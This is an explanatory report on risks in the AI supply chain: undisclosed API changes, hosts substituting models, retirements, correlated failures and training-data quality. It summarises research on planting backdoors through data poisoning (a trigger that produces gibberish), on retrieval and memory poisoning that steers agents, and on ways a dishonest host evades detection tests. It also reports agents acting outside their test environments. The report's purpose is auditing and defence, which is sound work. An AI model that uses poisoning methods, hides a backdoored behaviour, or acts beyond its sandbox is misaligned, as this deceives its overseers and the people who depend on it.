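Even when a customer pins a model snapshot, the supplier can still change the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a user's request), the safety filters, or the rules that send requests to one model or another. On three occasions in 2025, Grok ran on the social network X with a modified system prompt. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) report in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that xAI blamed rogue employees for two of these changes and a bad update for the third.

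The best-known early work on changing models is a 2023 study by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, which compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks and found that their behaviour had shifted. Chauvin and colleagues object that the versions were openly different. The result supports retesting before an upgrade, but it doesn't establish that a supplier changed a model while claiming to keep it the same. Chauvin and colleagues also point out that the method takes thousands of queries, which makes it expensive to repeat. An independent project that ran a benchmark on five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost five dollars a day.

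Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper method. Some APIs return, with each piece of text, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely candidates. The researchers send the single letter "x", ask for one piece of text, and record these log probabilities. The values vary slightly between identical requests, so a single difference is not evidence of a change. The researchers instead average the values over a number of requests in each of two periods and compare the averages. To test whether the gap could be due to chance, they shuffle the requests between the two periods many times and count how often the resulting gap is at least as large.

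The method could detect a single step of extra training in small open models that the researchers altered themselves. A year of hourly checks would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for a method based on benchmark questions.

They then tracked 189 endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a particular model) from ten companies every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. 34 of them affected models with openly published weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable. The researchers asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Fireworks and xAI did not reply.

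No supplier confirmed any of the 37 changes, so the count depends on the researchers' threshold. They set it high, at twelve standard deviations above an endpoint's usual variation, which makes false alarms unlikely but small changes easy to miss. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, or an improvement from a decline. They found no changes in OpenAI's 19 endpoints over a combined 6.9 years of tracking. If changes occur at random, that result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.43 changes per endpoint per year.

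*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way to detect changes in a model from the text of its answers, without log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, returned log probabilities. The method searches for "border inputs", which are prompts on which the model is almost equally likely to give either of two answers. On these prompts, a tiny change in the model can visibly alter how often each answer appears. The paper reports that the method costs a thirtieth as much as comparable methods and was tried on 131 endpoints.

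### Is the host running the advertised model?

Many companies sell access to models they did not develop. They can save money by quantizing a model, which means storing its parameters with fewer digits, or by substituting a smaller one. They may also add a watermark or set an option incorrectly. Customers have difficulty detecting these changes because they see only the model's answers, which vary even when the model is unaltered.

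Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a standard statistical problem. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy of the model and from the host, then asks whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. Their preferred test scores the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they match. Let $\bar{k}_{PP}$ be the average similarity between two answers from the trusted copy, $\bar{k}_{QQ}$ the same for the host, and $\bar{k}_{PQ}$ the average between one answer from each. The test statistic is

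$$\bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\,\bar{k}_{PQ}$$

Suppose the prompt asks for a colour and a number. The trusted copy answers "red 7" and "red 4", which match in one position, and the host answers "blue 7" twice, which match in two. Comparing each of the trusted copy's answers with each of the host's gives an average of 0.5 matches, so the statistic is 1 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 2. If both ran the same model, the statistic would average zero over many repetitions. Four answers are far too few to rule out chance, so the researchers used 25 prompts with about ten answers each. In simulations, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a quantized or watermarked model.

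In summer 2024 the researchers applied the test to 31 endpoints at nine companies that served four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from the weights Meta had released. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and on one task its version of a small Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5-Turbo was. (One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no audited company saw the results before publication.)

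A failed test does not establish that the answers are worse. On a set of programming tasks, larger statistical differences were only moderately correlated with larger differences in accuracy. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, measured the effect of quantization directly. One quantized 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 77.8% on MMLU, against 78.2% for the original, while a smaller Llama model's score on the MATH benchmark fell from 20.4% to 15.2%. Quantization can therefore reduce accuracy a little or a lot, depending on the model and the task.

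Cai and colleagues also showed how a dishonest host could avoid detection. When the host sent only 20% of requests to a quantized copy, the test based on matching positions did no better than chance. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style identified quantized versions about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking the model for its name also fails, because the host can tell it to give a different one. A host that recognises well-known benchmark questions can send those to the real model and everything else to the cheaper one.

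Log probabilities are a stronger signal, but the tester needs a copy of the model to compare them with, and the host can stop returning them. Cai and colleagues see more promise in trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that can certify which program and weights they are running. In their trial with 64 simultaneous requests, using one reduced the text produced per second by less than 3%. But the host has to offer the service, and the customer has to trust the hardware maker instead of the host.

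Unofficial resellers are riskier. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 "shadow APIs", services that resell access to leading models without documenting where they get it, often to customers in countries the developers don't serve. These services appeared in 187 research papers. The researchers audited 24 endpoints at three of the most popular services. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers with those of known models, and three more deviated substantially. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of medical questions correctly through Google's API but only about 37% through the resellers.

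Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint can support, but not prove, a conclusion about which model is running, and they limit their findings on behaviour to the three services they tested. The same failure rate may not apply to a deployer that has a contract with an official host, but a deployer that buys through a cheap intermediary has good reason to run a test.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, made such a test very cheap. They repeatedly ask a model to choose a letter, number or colour from a short list, because each model has its own favourites. Five such questions and 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents on the four models they priced. Each question gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if both endpoints behave identically. The researchers then combine the p-values with the Cauchy method,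 which with equal weights on *J* questions is

$$T = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\tan\bigl[(0.5-p_j)\,\pi\bigr], \qquad p \approx 0.5 - \frac{\arctan T}{\pi}$$

If four questions give p-values of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and the fifth gives 0.001, the combined p-value is about 0.005. One revealing question is therefore enough to detect a substitution, which is useful because two models may answer differently when asked for a favourite number but alike when asked for a favourite colour. Miao and colleagues tried all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models for another and report high detection rates.

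An honest host can also fail their test. For some models, even a minor change in settings led to a rejection, although the model was the same. Hosts may openly state the reasons for such differences. For example, Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not. A failed test is therefore a reason for a deployer to question the host and rerun its own test cases.

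All these comparisons require a reference that the tester trusts. For a closed model, this is usually the developer's own API, so the tester can check a reseller but not the developer itself.

### When access ends or narrows

A supplier can also stop offering a model. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Cohere retired one of its Command R models in September 2025, and Bedrock kept serving it until August 2026. Abraham and Bucknall take these dates from public records. A deployer has to follow the notices of the company that serves its requests, since the developer's dates may differ by months.

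When a supplier retires a model, most of the deployer's evidence about it also stops being useful. The firm tested the old model on its own invoices, and those results are only a rough guide to how the replacement will perform. If the firm needs ten weeks to choose a new model, adjust the prompts and test the result, a month's notice leaves it with a product it hasn't validated.

A supplier can end a deployer's access early if their contract allows it. Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to its API in July 2025 under a clause about competing products. Press reports at the time mentioned benchmarking among the reasons. Most deployers do not compete with their model supplier, but a deployer that sells its own AI tools may become a competitor when either company launches a new product.

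The intermediary may also close. Of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues studied, two stopped operating during the measurements and two more before publication. Only one of the 17 held a valid corporate registration, so customers of the others would have had trouble finding someone to complain to.

Suppliers can also break a product by withdrawing a feature while the model itself remains available. On 24 September 2025, within a single hour, requests for fewer than 16 tokens (pieces of text) from the GPT-4.1 models began to fail on OpenRouter. Chauvin and colleagues noticed because they were monitoring the models with one-token requests. A product that used one-token answers to sort emails into "urgent" and "other" would have received an error instead of a label. Several suppliers also removed or restricted an option for adjusting the probabilities of individual words after researchers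 showed that it leaked information about the models.

### Packages, data and evaluators

Services that appear separate can depend on the same software. Eleven of the 17 shadow APIs ran on open-source software for reselling model access, mainly OneAPI and its offshoot NewAPI. These packages manage access keys, route requests and retry failed ones. Zhang and colleagues do not report a fault in either package, but a fault could affect all eleven services at once, and switching between them would then not help a customer.

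Customers of an official supplier also depend on shared software packages. The program that connects the invoice reader to its model holds the firm's access key and handles every invoice. If someone slipped malicious code into an update, that code could copy the key and the invoices. The model would continue to work normally, so no test of its accuracy would reveal the theft. Installing only exact versions that have already been checked reduces this danger but delays security fixes.

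False retrieval data can cause errors even when the model works correctly. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers steered an AI system's later actions by planting false documents in the material it searches or false entries in its memory. In the invoice example, someone who changed an account number in the purchased database could redirect payments even if the model copied every figure correctly. Evaluation suppliers can also fail. Pan and colleagues refer to cybersecurity tests in which AI agents affected real systems outside the intended test environment.

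### Four services in series

Suppose the invoice reader needs four services, and each of them is available 99.5% of the time. If they fail independently, all four are available at once

$$0.995^4 \approx 0.980$$

of the time. In a 30-day month of 720 hours, the invoice reader is therefore unavailable for about 14 hours, although each supplier can truthfully report only 3.6 hours of downtime.

In practice, failures are often connected. Two of the services may rent machines from the same cloud company, or one update to a shared package may break several of them. Such connections reduce total downtime when the product needs all the services at once. The firm would lose only 3.6 hours if all four always failed together, compared with 14.4 hours if their failures never overlapped, which is slightly more than under independence.

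A backup supplier helps less when it shares infrastructure with the main one. Two independent model suppliers, each available 99.5% of the time, would both be down together for about one minute a month. If a fifth of each supplier's downtime came from a cloud region they shared, they would be down together for about 44 minutes a month. A deployer that multiplied the two downtime rates would therefore underestimate the joint downtime by a factor of about forty.

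An available service can still give wrong answers, and errors can also be connected. The evidence is clearest for agents that share a model, which tend to fail on the same cases. A second supplier's model is likely to be less similar. When Gao and colleagues compared 13 models, those from the same family usually produced more similar text than those of the same size from different families. This suggests that a backup from another family is better, but similar wording is only indirect evidence of similar mistakes. In a few of their comparisons, two versions both failed nearly every programming task but wrote very different code.

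Models from different suppliers can still make the same errors, because their training data overlap or because they receive the same faulty input. If the text-extraction package drops a minus sign, both models read the credit note as a bill. Pan and colleagues argue that adding another stage to a system helps little unless it brings new information or a meaningful check. A second model would be a better check here if it saw the original scan rather than only the extracted text.

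The firm can measure how much the two models' errors overlap by using invoices that clerks have already checked. Suppose model A misreads 50 of 1,000 invoices and model B misreads 40. If their errors were independent, both would fail on about two invoices, and B would be right on about 48 of the 50 that A misreads. If both fail on 20, B is right on only 30 of A's 50. The firm should also count how often the two give the same wrong amount, since comparing their answers won't expose those errors.

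### What suppliers disclose

Suppliers publish a lot about their models, but customers can rarely match this information to the model they are using. Of the nine companies Abraham and Bucknall studied, seven published numerical safety results, and six compared new versions with old ones. Only Anthropic named a fixed snapshot that customers can request, and some of its figures were the highest values from several internal versions. None of the companies offered a way to confirm that the model answering a request was the one evaluated.

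OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but customers request snapshots with a date in the name. The report does not state which snapshot produced the results, so a deployer can't tell whether they apply to the version it has pinned.

Eight of the nine companies kept public release notes, but only two marked changes relevant to safety. None of the seven that also ran a chatbot disclosed which model snapshot it was using, so a manager who tries out a model in the chatbot may be testing a different version from the one the firm will buy. On average, the companies earned 44% of the available points.

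One researcher assigned the scores, and a second checked whether the evidence supported them but did not score the companies independently. Meta's low score may also reflect restricted access to its API during part of the study. The finding that no company offers an external check is more reliable, because a single counterexample would have refuted it and the researchers searched for one. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on a much wider range of disclosures, is consistent with this finding. Its 2025 edition listed information about models after release among the weakest areas.

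Better disclosure is technically possible. The host Replicate identifies each deployed version by a hash, a short code calculated from the files, so any change to the files changes the code. Customers can still request old versions. Together AI states how far it has quantized each model, which none of the other six hosts in the study did.

Suppliers' incident records also leave out how much customers used the service, which matters here as it did for the self-driving cars. Chauvin and colleagues recorded the most suspected changes at Chutes, with 11, compared with 9 at Fireworks. But they monitored Chutes for a combined 13.0 endpoint-years and Fireworks for 4.1, so Fireworks had the higher rate, at 2.2 changes per endpoint-year against 0.8 for Chutes. A supplier with eleven incidents on its status page could therefore have a poor service, a popular one, or a policy of reporting every minor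 fault.

### Reviewing a supplier

NIST's risk framework covers suppliers in three places. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the headings. "Govern 6" calls for policies on third-party software, data and other supply-chain issues, "Map 4" for examining the risks and benefits of every component, and "Manage 3" for managing risks from third parties. The profile adds that each organisation should take on the tasks for which it has the necessary information and ability, or substantially more of them than others in the chain. For example, a model's developer is best placed to test a new version for dangerous abilities.

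A review can start with an inventory of every model, dataset, package, tool and service in the product, with its exact version and owner. An inventory in a standard machine-readable format is called an AI bill of materials. It should include the suppliers' own suppliers where the firm can identify them, because services that seem independent may share a cloud region. It should also record how each item's failure would affect the product. For example, an invoicing product may delay a few invoices when its database of company addresses is unavailable, but it can't process any without its model.

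Next, the firm can check the suppliers' documents to find out which snapshot was evaluated, whether the name in its own program refers to a snapshot or an alias, and how the evaluator's tests differ from its own use. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give technical information to companies that build systems on them, so a European deployer has some legal basis for requesting it. The rules are less helpful about changes. Abraham and Bucknall object that the Act and its related guidance use terms such as "substantial" change without clear behavioural thresholds. The Commission's guidelines do give a threshold based on computing power, but it applies mainly to further training and not to a new filter or system prompt.

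The contract can be more precise than the law. Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger for regulators, and a deployer could write versions of them into an agreement:

| What changes | What the supplier must do |
| --- | --- |
| Results on an agreed set of tests move by more than a stated amount, or the model gains a dangerous ability | Evaluate the model again in full |
| The model's answers to a large fixed set of prompts drift beyond a limit | Update the documentation |
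| The supplier changes a system prompt, filter, search system, tool or routing rule | Record the change and report it within a fixed period |

These limits come without tested values, and a supplier could tune its model to the agreed prompts while other behaviour drifted. A small customer may also have too little bargaining power to get such terms, but it can still ask for a minimum notice period before a model is retired, based on how long its own testing takes.

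The firm should check whether the contract permits testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies either prohibited benchmarking or restricted competing uses in words that might also cover benchmarking. Cohere prohibited using its service for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes", although it ranked near the top for transparency. These clauses are probably not meant to stop a firm from checking its own invoices, but written permission would remove the doubt.

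The firm can then pin whatever its suppliers allow, including the model snapshot, the packages and its own prompts. If the model is openly published, the firm could also run the weights itself. It would control every update, but it would have to handle the hardware, security and repairs that it had previously paid a host for.

A regression test checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. The firm runs the same set of invoices through the old and new versions and compares the results invoice by invoice, because overall accuracy can hide new errors. If a new model corrects ten old errors and makes ten new ones, its accuracy is unchanged, but all ten new errors may be on credit notes. The set also has to be large enough to include rare faults. A fault that affects one invoice in a hundred will probably appear in a random sample of 300, but has only a 39% chance of appearing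 in a sample of 50. The test should also cover the format of the answers, since a misplaced comma can stop the next program from reading a correct amount.

Pinning doesn't prevent every change, so the firm also needs monitoring. It is sensible to run a cheap check often and have it trigger the full regression test, as Chauvin and colleagues suggest. The alarm threshold must be strict, because an hourly check at the usual 5% significance level would produce more than 400 false alarms a year. A check based on simple prompts will miss problems elsewhere in the system, so the firm should also watch for a rise in tool errors, unusually long runs and corrections by clerks.

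Finally, the firm needs a backup that it has tested. Prompts written for one model may work badly with another, and an unused account may have expired or have too low a limit for a full day's invoices. The firm can run its regression set through the backup every month and occasionally switch real work to it for an hour.

Sometimes the best fallback is to wait or do the work by hand rather than switch to another model. The firm could hold its invoices until the main service returns, because an invoice can usually wait a day and a wrong payment may be difficult to recover. A hospital ward cannot postpone its evening handover, so its nurses need to be able to write the summaries themselves. To do that, they need access to the records during the outage and enough practice to finish in time.

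## Training-data quality in training experiments and dataset audits

A firm can test a supplier's model and negotiate the contract, but it usually can't see the model's training data. Most of what is known about the effect of training data comes from researchers who train models on different datasets and compare the results, or who inspect the datasets directly.

### What makes training data good

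Data quality has several parts, and a dataset can be good in one and bad in another.

| Part | Meaning | How an invoice dataset could fall short (invented examples) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | The text and labels are correct | A clerk typed the subtotal as the total |
| Coverage | The data include the cases that the intended use involves | There are no credit notes |
| Duplication | The same item appears no more often than it should | One supplier's monthly bill appears 400 times |
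| Freshness | The data match current facts | The tax rates predate a change in the law |
| Provenance | A record shows the data's origin and later changes | Nobody knows who typed the labels |
| Freedom from tampering | Nobody has altered the data to change the model's behaviour | A former contractor planted false examples |

Data quality also depends on what the model is for. Emails full of spelling mistakes are poor training data for a model that drafts contracts, but a model that sorts customers' emails needs to be trained on them.

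### How a controlled training experiment works

To compare datasets, researchers train a separate model on each one and give all the models the same tests. They keep the model design, amount of training text and training options the same. Since only the data differ, any gap between the scores must come from the data or from chance.

Models trained on the same data can score differently because training begins from random values and presents the text in random order. If two such models score 40% and 41%, a half-point gain with a new filter does not show that the filter works. Researchers can measure this variation by repeating some runs, but each repeat takes as much computation as the original.

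The result also depends on the tests. A dataset that happens to contain the test questions will seem better than it is, and one that improves exam scores may not help a model process invoices.

### Filtering and deduplication

Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that contains a lot of advertising, menus and broken text. *DataComp-LM* (Li and colleagues, 2024) set up a competition to find better filters, with a pool of 240 trillion tokens, fixed training recipes for models of several sizes, and 53 tests. The filter that worked best was a small classifier trained to recognise text resembling good answers to questions. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on the filtered text, scored 64% on MMLU. People's judgments of which pages were good poorly predicted which filter would produce the better model.

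FineWeb-Edu, another 2024 dataset, was filtered with a classifier trained to copy a language model's ratings of pages for educational value. The filter kept 1.3 trillion of about 15 trillion tokens. A model trained on the filtered text scored 37% on MMLU and 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions, compared with 33% and 46% for a model trained on the same amount of unfiltered text. Both tests use exam questions, and the filter favours the kind of text that helps with exams, so these gains are weak evidence about other uses.

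Deduplication removes repeated text, which otherwise takes up training time and makes a model more likely to memorise passages, but removing too much can leave worse training data. The FineWeb team compared removing duplicates within each snapshot of the web with removing them across all snapshots. In one old snapshot, the stricter method removed over 90% of the text, and a model trained on the removed text did better than one trained on what was left. Good pages tend to stay online and appear in many snapshots, so the stricter method removed them and left text with more advertisements and keyword lists.

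Strict filtering also becomes less practical as models grow. A developer that wanted to train on 13 trillion tokens would have to use every page in FineWeb-Edu ten times. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that up to four passes over the same text are almost as useful as new text, and that further passes help less. *RePro* (2025) reports that standard filters often discard a large part of the web data that developers collect.

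More recent open recipes therefore try to keep more text. NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC (2025) combined several classifiers and used a language model to rewrite some of the pages. On MMLU, a model trained on the full dataset matched one trained on DataComp-LM's best set, although Nemotron-CC had about four times as many unique tokens of real text. The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 (2025) discards the worst pages and repeats the best ones more often. FineWeb2 (2025) adapts its filters to each of more than 1,000 languages, because a threshold tuned on English may discard good text in another language.

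*RePro* trains a model to rewrite web pages faithfully. A rewritten page may be clearer than the original, but the model can change a fact or make every page sound alike. *RePro* also mentions ProX and RefineX, which are more restrictive methods that limit the model to a fixed set of edits, such as deleting text or standardising its format.

### What low-quality text does

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained existing models further on posts from the social network X. They compared short, popular posts with longer, less popular ones and kept the amount of text the same. As the share of short, popular posts rose from 0 to 100%, one model's score on a set of science questions fell from 74.9% to 57.2%. Further training on clean text repaired only part of the damage. Training only on short, popular posts is an extreme case, and a developer that mixes a few of them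 into a large dataset should expect a much smaller effect.

Removing all toxic text from training data can also have drawbacks. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), researchers added text from a toxic internet forum to the training data of small models. A later correction step reduced toxic output with less damage to other abilities than in models trained without that text, perhaps because the models had learned to distinguish toxic text from other text. The effect of filtering can therefore depend on the training that follows.

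### Model collapse

Web pages increasingly contain text written by language models, so new models learn partly from old ones. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) tested an extreme case in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a new dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Quality fell from generation to generation, and the ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

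When a model is trained on another model's output, rare cases disappear first. Suppose one invoice in a thousand has an unusual layout, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly generates 1,000 invoices. There is a 37% chance that none of them has that layout, in which case a model trained only on these invoices could not learn it.

When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original data in every generation, the model got only slightly worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) then argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers don't usually throw away their old data. A simple case illustrates the difference. Suppose each "model" is just an estimate of an average, and each generation adds *n* measurements with variance σ². If each generation uses only new measurements generated by the previous model, a fresh error is added every time, and after *t* generations the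 variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,t$$

If each generation instead adds the new measurements to all the old ones, the new batch is only one *t*-th of the total. Its error counts for 1/*t* as much, and the variance is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{t^2}\right) < 1.65\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

After ten generations, the variance is ten times the original if new data replace the old, and 1.55 times if the data accumulate. Ten batches of real measurements would have reduced the variance to a tenth of the original. Keeping the real data prevents collapse in this example, but the generated data add no information and make the estimate slightly worse.

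*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) similarly proves that, for bell-shaped distributions, expected damage keeps growing if generated data replace real data. It concludes that even 1% real data changes the outcome qualitatively. This seems to contradict a result that *Context Collapse* (2026) describes as "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving.

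The two results can both be true because a bounded error can still stop shrinking. Suppose 0.1% of the measurements come from a source that is off by one standard deviation. The estimate is off by 0.001 standard deviations because of that source, however many measurements there are. With 10,000 measurements, random error is ten times larger than this fixed error. Beyond about a million measurements, the fixed error dominates, and adding data from the same mixture barely improves the estimate. *Context Collapse* also cites a 2025 criticism that researchers use "model collapse" for several distinct failures, which helps explain why they disagree about whether it is avoidable.

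Real training also differs from these examples because developers usually select or correct generated text. For example, a program that discards wrong answers to arithmetic problems adds information that the generating model lacked. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) studied large-scale training on one round of generated text. Performance did not necessarily get worse, and the right kind of generated text, mixed with natural text in the right proportion, brought substantial benefits. However, generated textbooks produced some of the patterns that the collapse papers describe. Because the study covered only one round, it can't rule out damage that builds up over many rounds.

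An average score may also not show the damage. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) examined a Llama model with 8 billion parameters trained on instructions and answers it had generated. On GSM8K's mathematics problems, the training tended to strengthen skills that were already strong and weaken poorly supported ones. A firm that fine-tunes an invoice-reading model on the model's own output should therefore test it separately on credit notes and other rare documents.

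### Data poisoning

Someone who can edit web pages can try to plant text that changes how a future model behaves. One such change is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests are unlikely to find a backdoor because the model otherwise behaves normally.

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, to poison a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave most of the larger models proportionally more clean text. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents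 intended to plant a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish when its input contained a trigger.

The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. It worked on the largest model even though the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens, less than a twentieth of their 0.0035% share for the smallest model.

Whether an attack needs a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the data matters because training sets keep growing. The largest model in the study was trained on 260 billion tokens. If an attack needed 0.1% of them, the attacker would have to plant about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study, and twice as many for a dataset twice the size. If 250 documents are enough at any size, a larger dataset gives no protection and offers more places to plant them. Developers also couldn't assume that a suspicious source is harmless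 just because it supplies a tiny share of the data.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack succeeded, even when they increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

The study did not establish that 250 documents could compromise a current commercial model. Its largest model was much smaller than today's leading ones. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and earlier evidence is inconclusive. Further training on clean data weakened one of their backdoors. They tested only a few simple behaviours, and more complicated ones might need more documents. The result is a good reason to stop treating size as a defence, but deployers can't use it to estimate how likely their own models are to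 have a backdoor.

### From small models to large ones

Developers use small models to choose training data because they can't afford to train a large one on every candidate dataset. *DataDecide* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, tested this method by training models of several sizes on 25 datasets. In comparisons of two datasets, the one that produced the better model at 150 million parameters also did so at 1 billion about 80% of the time. Small experiments are therefore useful for eliminating bad datasets but less reliable for choosing between two good ones.

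Even a model with 1 billion parameters is small by current standards. If a test is too hard for all the small models, a dataset that would help a large one appears useless. Small models also need too little text to use up the filtered pages, so the experiment may favour a filter that is too strict for a large model.

The poisoning result held across the range the team tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but applying it to a model many times larger is still an extrapolation. The first experiments on model collapse used a small model, and many of the proofs concern distributions far simpler than language. They show how collapse could happen, but developers have to measure whether it is happening in their own training.

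### What audits of existing datasets found

Auditing a dataset doesn't require training a model. The simplest method is to draw a random sample and read it. If 10 of 200 sampled pages are in the wrong language, the share in the whole dataset is probably between about 2% and 9%.

In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer and colleagues (2022) audited 205 collections of text in individual languages, taken from five public datasets. At least 15 contained no usable text, and in many others fewer than half of the sentences were acceptable. The worst problems were in languages with little text online. Even auditors who didn't speak a language well could spot many of the faults, so the developers could have found them with little effort.

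Random samples are almost useless for finding poisoned documents. If 250 documents in a training set of 260 million were poisoned, an auditor who read 1,000 at random would have about a 0.1% chance of seeing even one. Defending against poisoning therefore requires searching the whole dataset, restricting who can contribute, or testing the finished model.

Label checks look for mistakes in the answers attached to the data. Northcutt and colleagues (2021) trained models on part of a dataset and used them to predict the labels of the rest. When a model confidently predicted a different label from the one given, people checked the item. About half of the flagged labels they checked were wrong, and the researchers estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3% across ten widely used test sets. The same method works on training data. It finds errors much faster than reading examples at random,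 but it misses errors that a model has learned to repeat.

Provenance tracing follows a dataset back to its sources. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and lawyers, traced more than 1,800 text datasets in its first audit. On popular hosting sites, more than 70% of the datasets had no stated licence, and more than half of the stated licences were wrong. In a later audit of nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets, fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences, but over 80% of the source content carried restrictions on commercial use. People who repackaged the data had often failed to pass on those restrictions.

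These findings are mainly about permission, and a wrongly licensed text can still be accurate. But a developer that doesn't know where its data came from will also have trouble removing a source that turns out to be false. The initiative's *Consent in Crisis* (2024) found that within about a year, websites had restricted crawlers' access to at least 5% of the text in C4, a widely used web dataset, and at least 28% of the text from its most important, actively maintained sources. A developer that respects these restrictions may end up with old copies of some of the best pages.

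### Dataset documentation

A datasheet records why and how somebody collected a dataset, what it contains, how they processed it and which uses they recommend. A model card documents a model in a similar way. Many developers don't provide these documents. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a study of 32,111 model documentation pages on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, in which only 44.2% of the models had a model card.

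A card may also omit information that other documents disclose. *ES-Trace* (2026) examined how far the makers of programming models disclose the origins of their data, scoring 20 aspects from 0 to 5. Technical papers averaged 2.47, compared with 1.77 for model cards and 1.58 for dataset cards. Standards for the cards cover 14 of the 20 aspects, but papers had the strongest disclosure on ten of these 14. Following references to other documents raised Code Llama's total from 43 to 71 out of 100, while Kimi K2.7 Code's total stayed at 22.

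### The European and Californian disclosure rules

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the summary's format. Developers must also list the websites that supplied the most data, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

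California's AB 2013 requires a "high-level summary" with 12 kinds of information, which Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* lists. The law covers generative AI that developers have made available to the public since January 2022.

| | EU template | AB 2013 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 2 August 2025 for new models, 2 August 2027 for older ones | 1 January 2026 |
| Sources | Public and private datasets, scraped websites and user data | Sources or owners of the datasets |
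| Model-generated data | Whether the developer used any, and from which models | Whether the developer used any |
| Processing | Respect for copyright opt-outs, and removal of illegal content | Whether and why the developer cleaned or changed the data |
| Enforcement | The EU's AI Office, since 2 August 2026, with possible fines | No enforcement provisions in the law |

In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain how AB 2013 became vaguer as it passed through the legislature. After objections about feasibility and trade secrets, legislators replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary" and allowed developers to give the number of data points as a range. One of the original reasons for asking about model-generated data was concern about model collapse. But a developer can comply by disclosing that it uses such data, without saying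 how much, so a reader can't judge that risk.

Neither set of rules requires a developer to report an error rate, a duplication rate or the results of a search for tampering. Even a complete summary therefore provides evidence mainly about provenance, and some about coverage.

### How well developers follow the rules

Blankvoort and colleagues searched in January 2026 for the training-data summaries required by the EU and found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored four summaries from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. Their method has 242 items, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1 before weighting. The Swiss model family Apertus scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, while Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. Microsoft answered a question about public data by saying that it follows the relevant laws on personal information. In *How Big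 AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), the same researchers argue that if small teams can produce a good summary, large companies can too.

These scores rate the documents, so a clear, complete summary of bad data can still score well. The method also skips questions that don't apply. Bria AI scored high partly because it trained only on licensed data, which requires relatively little disclosure.

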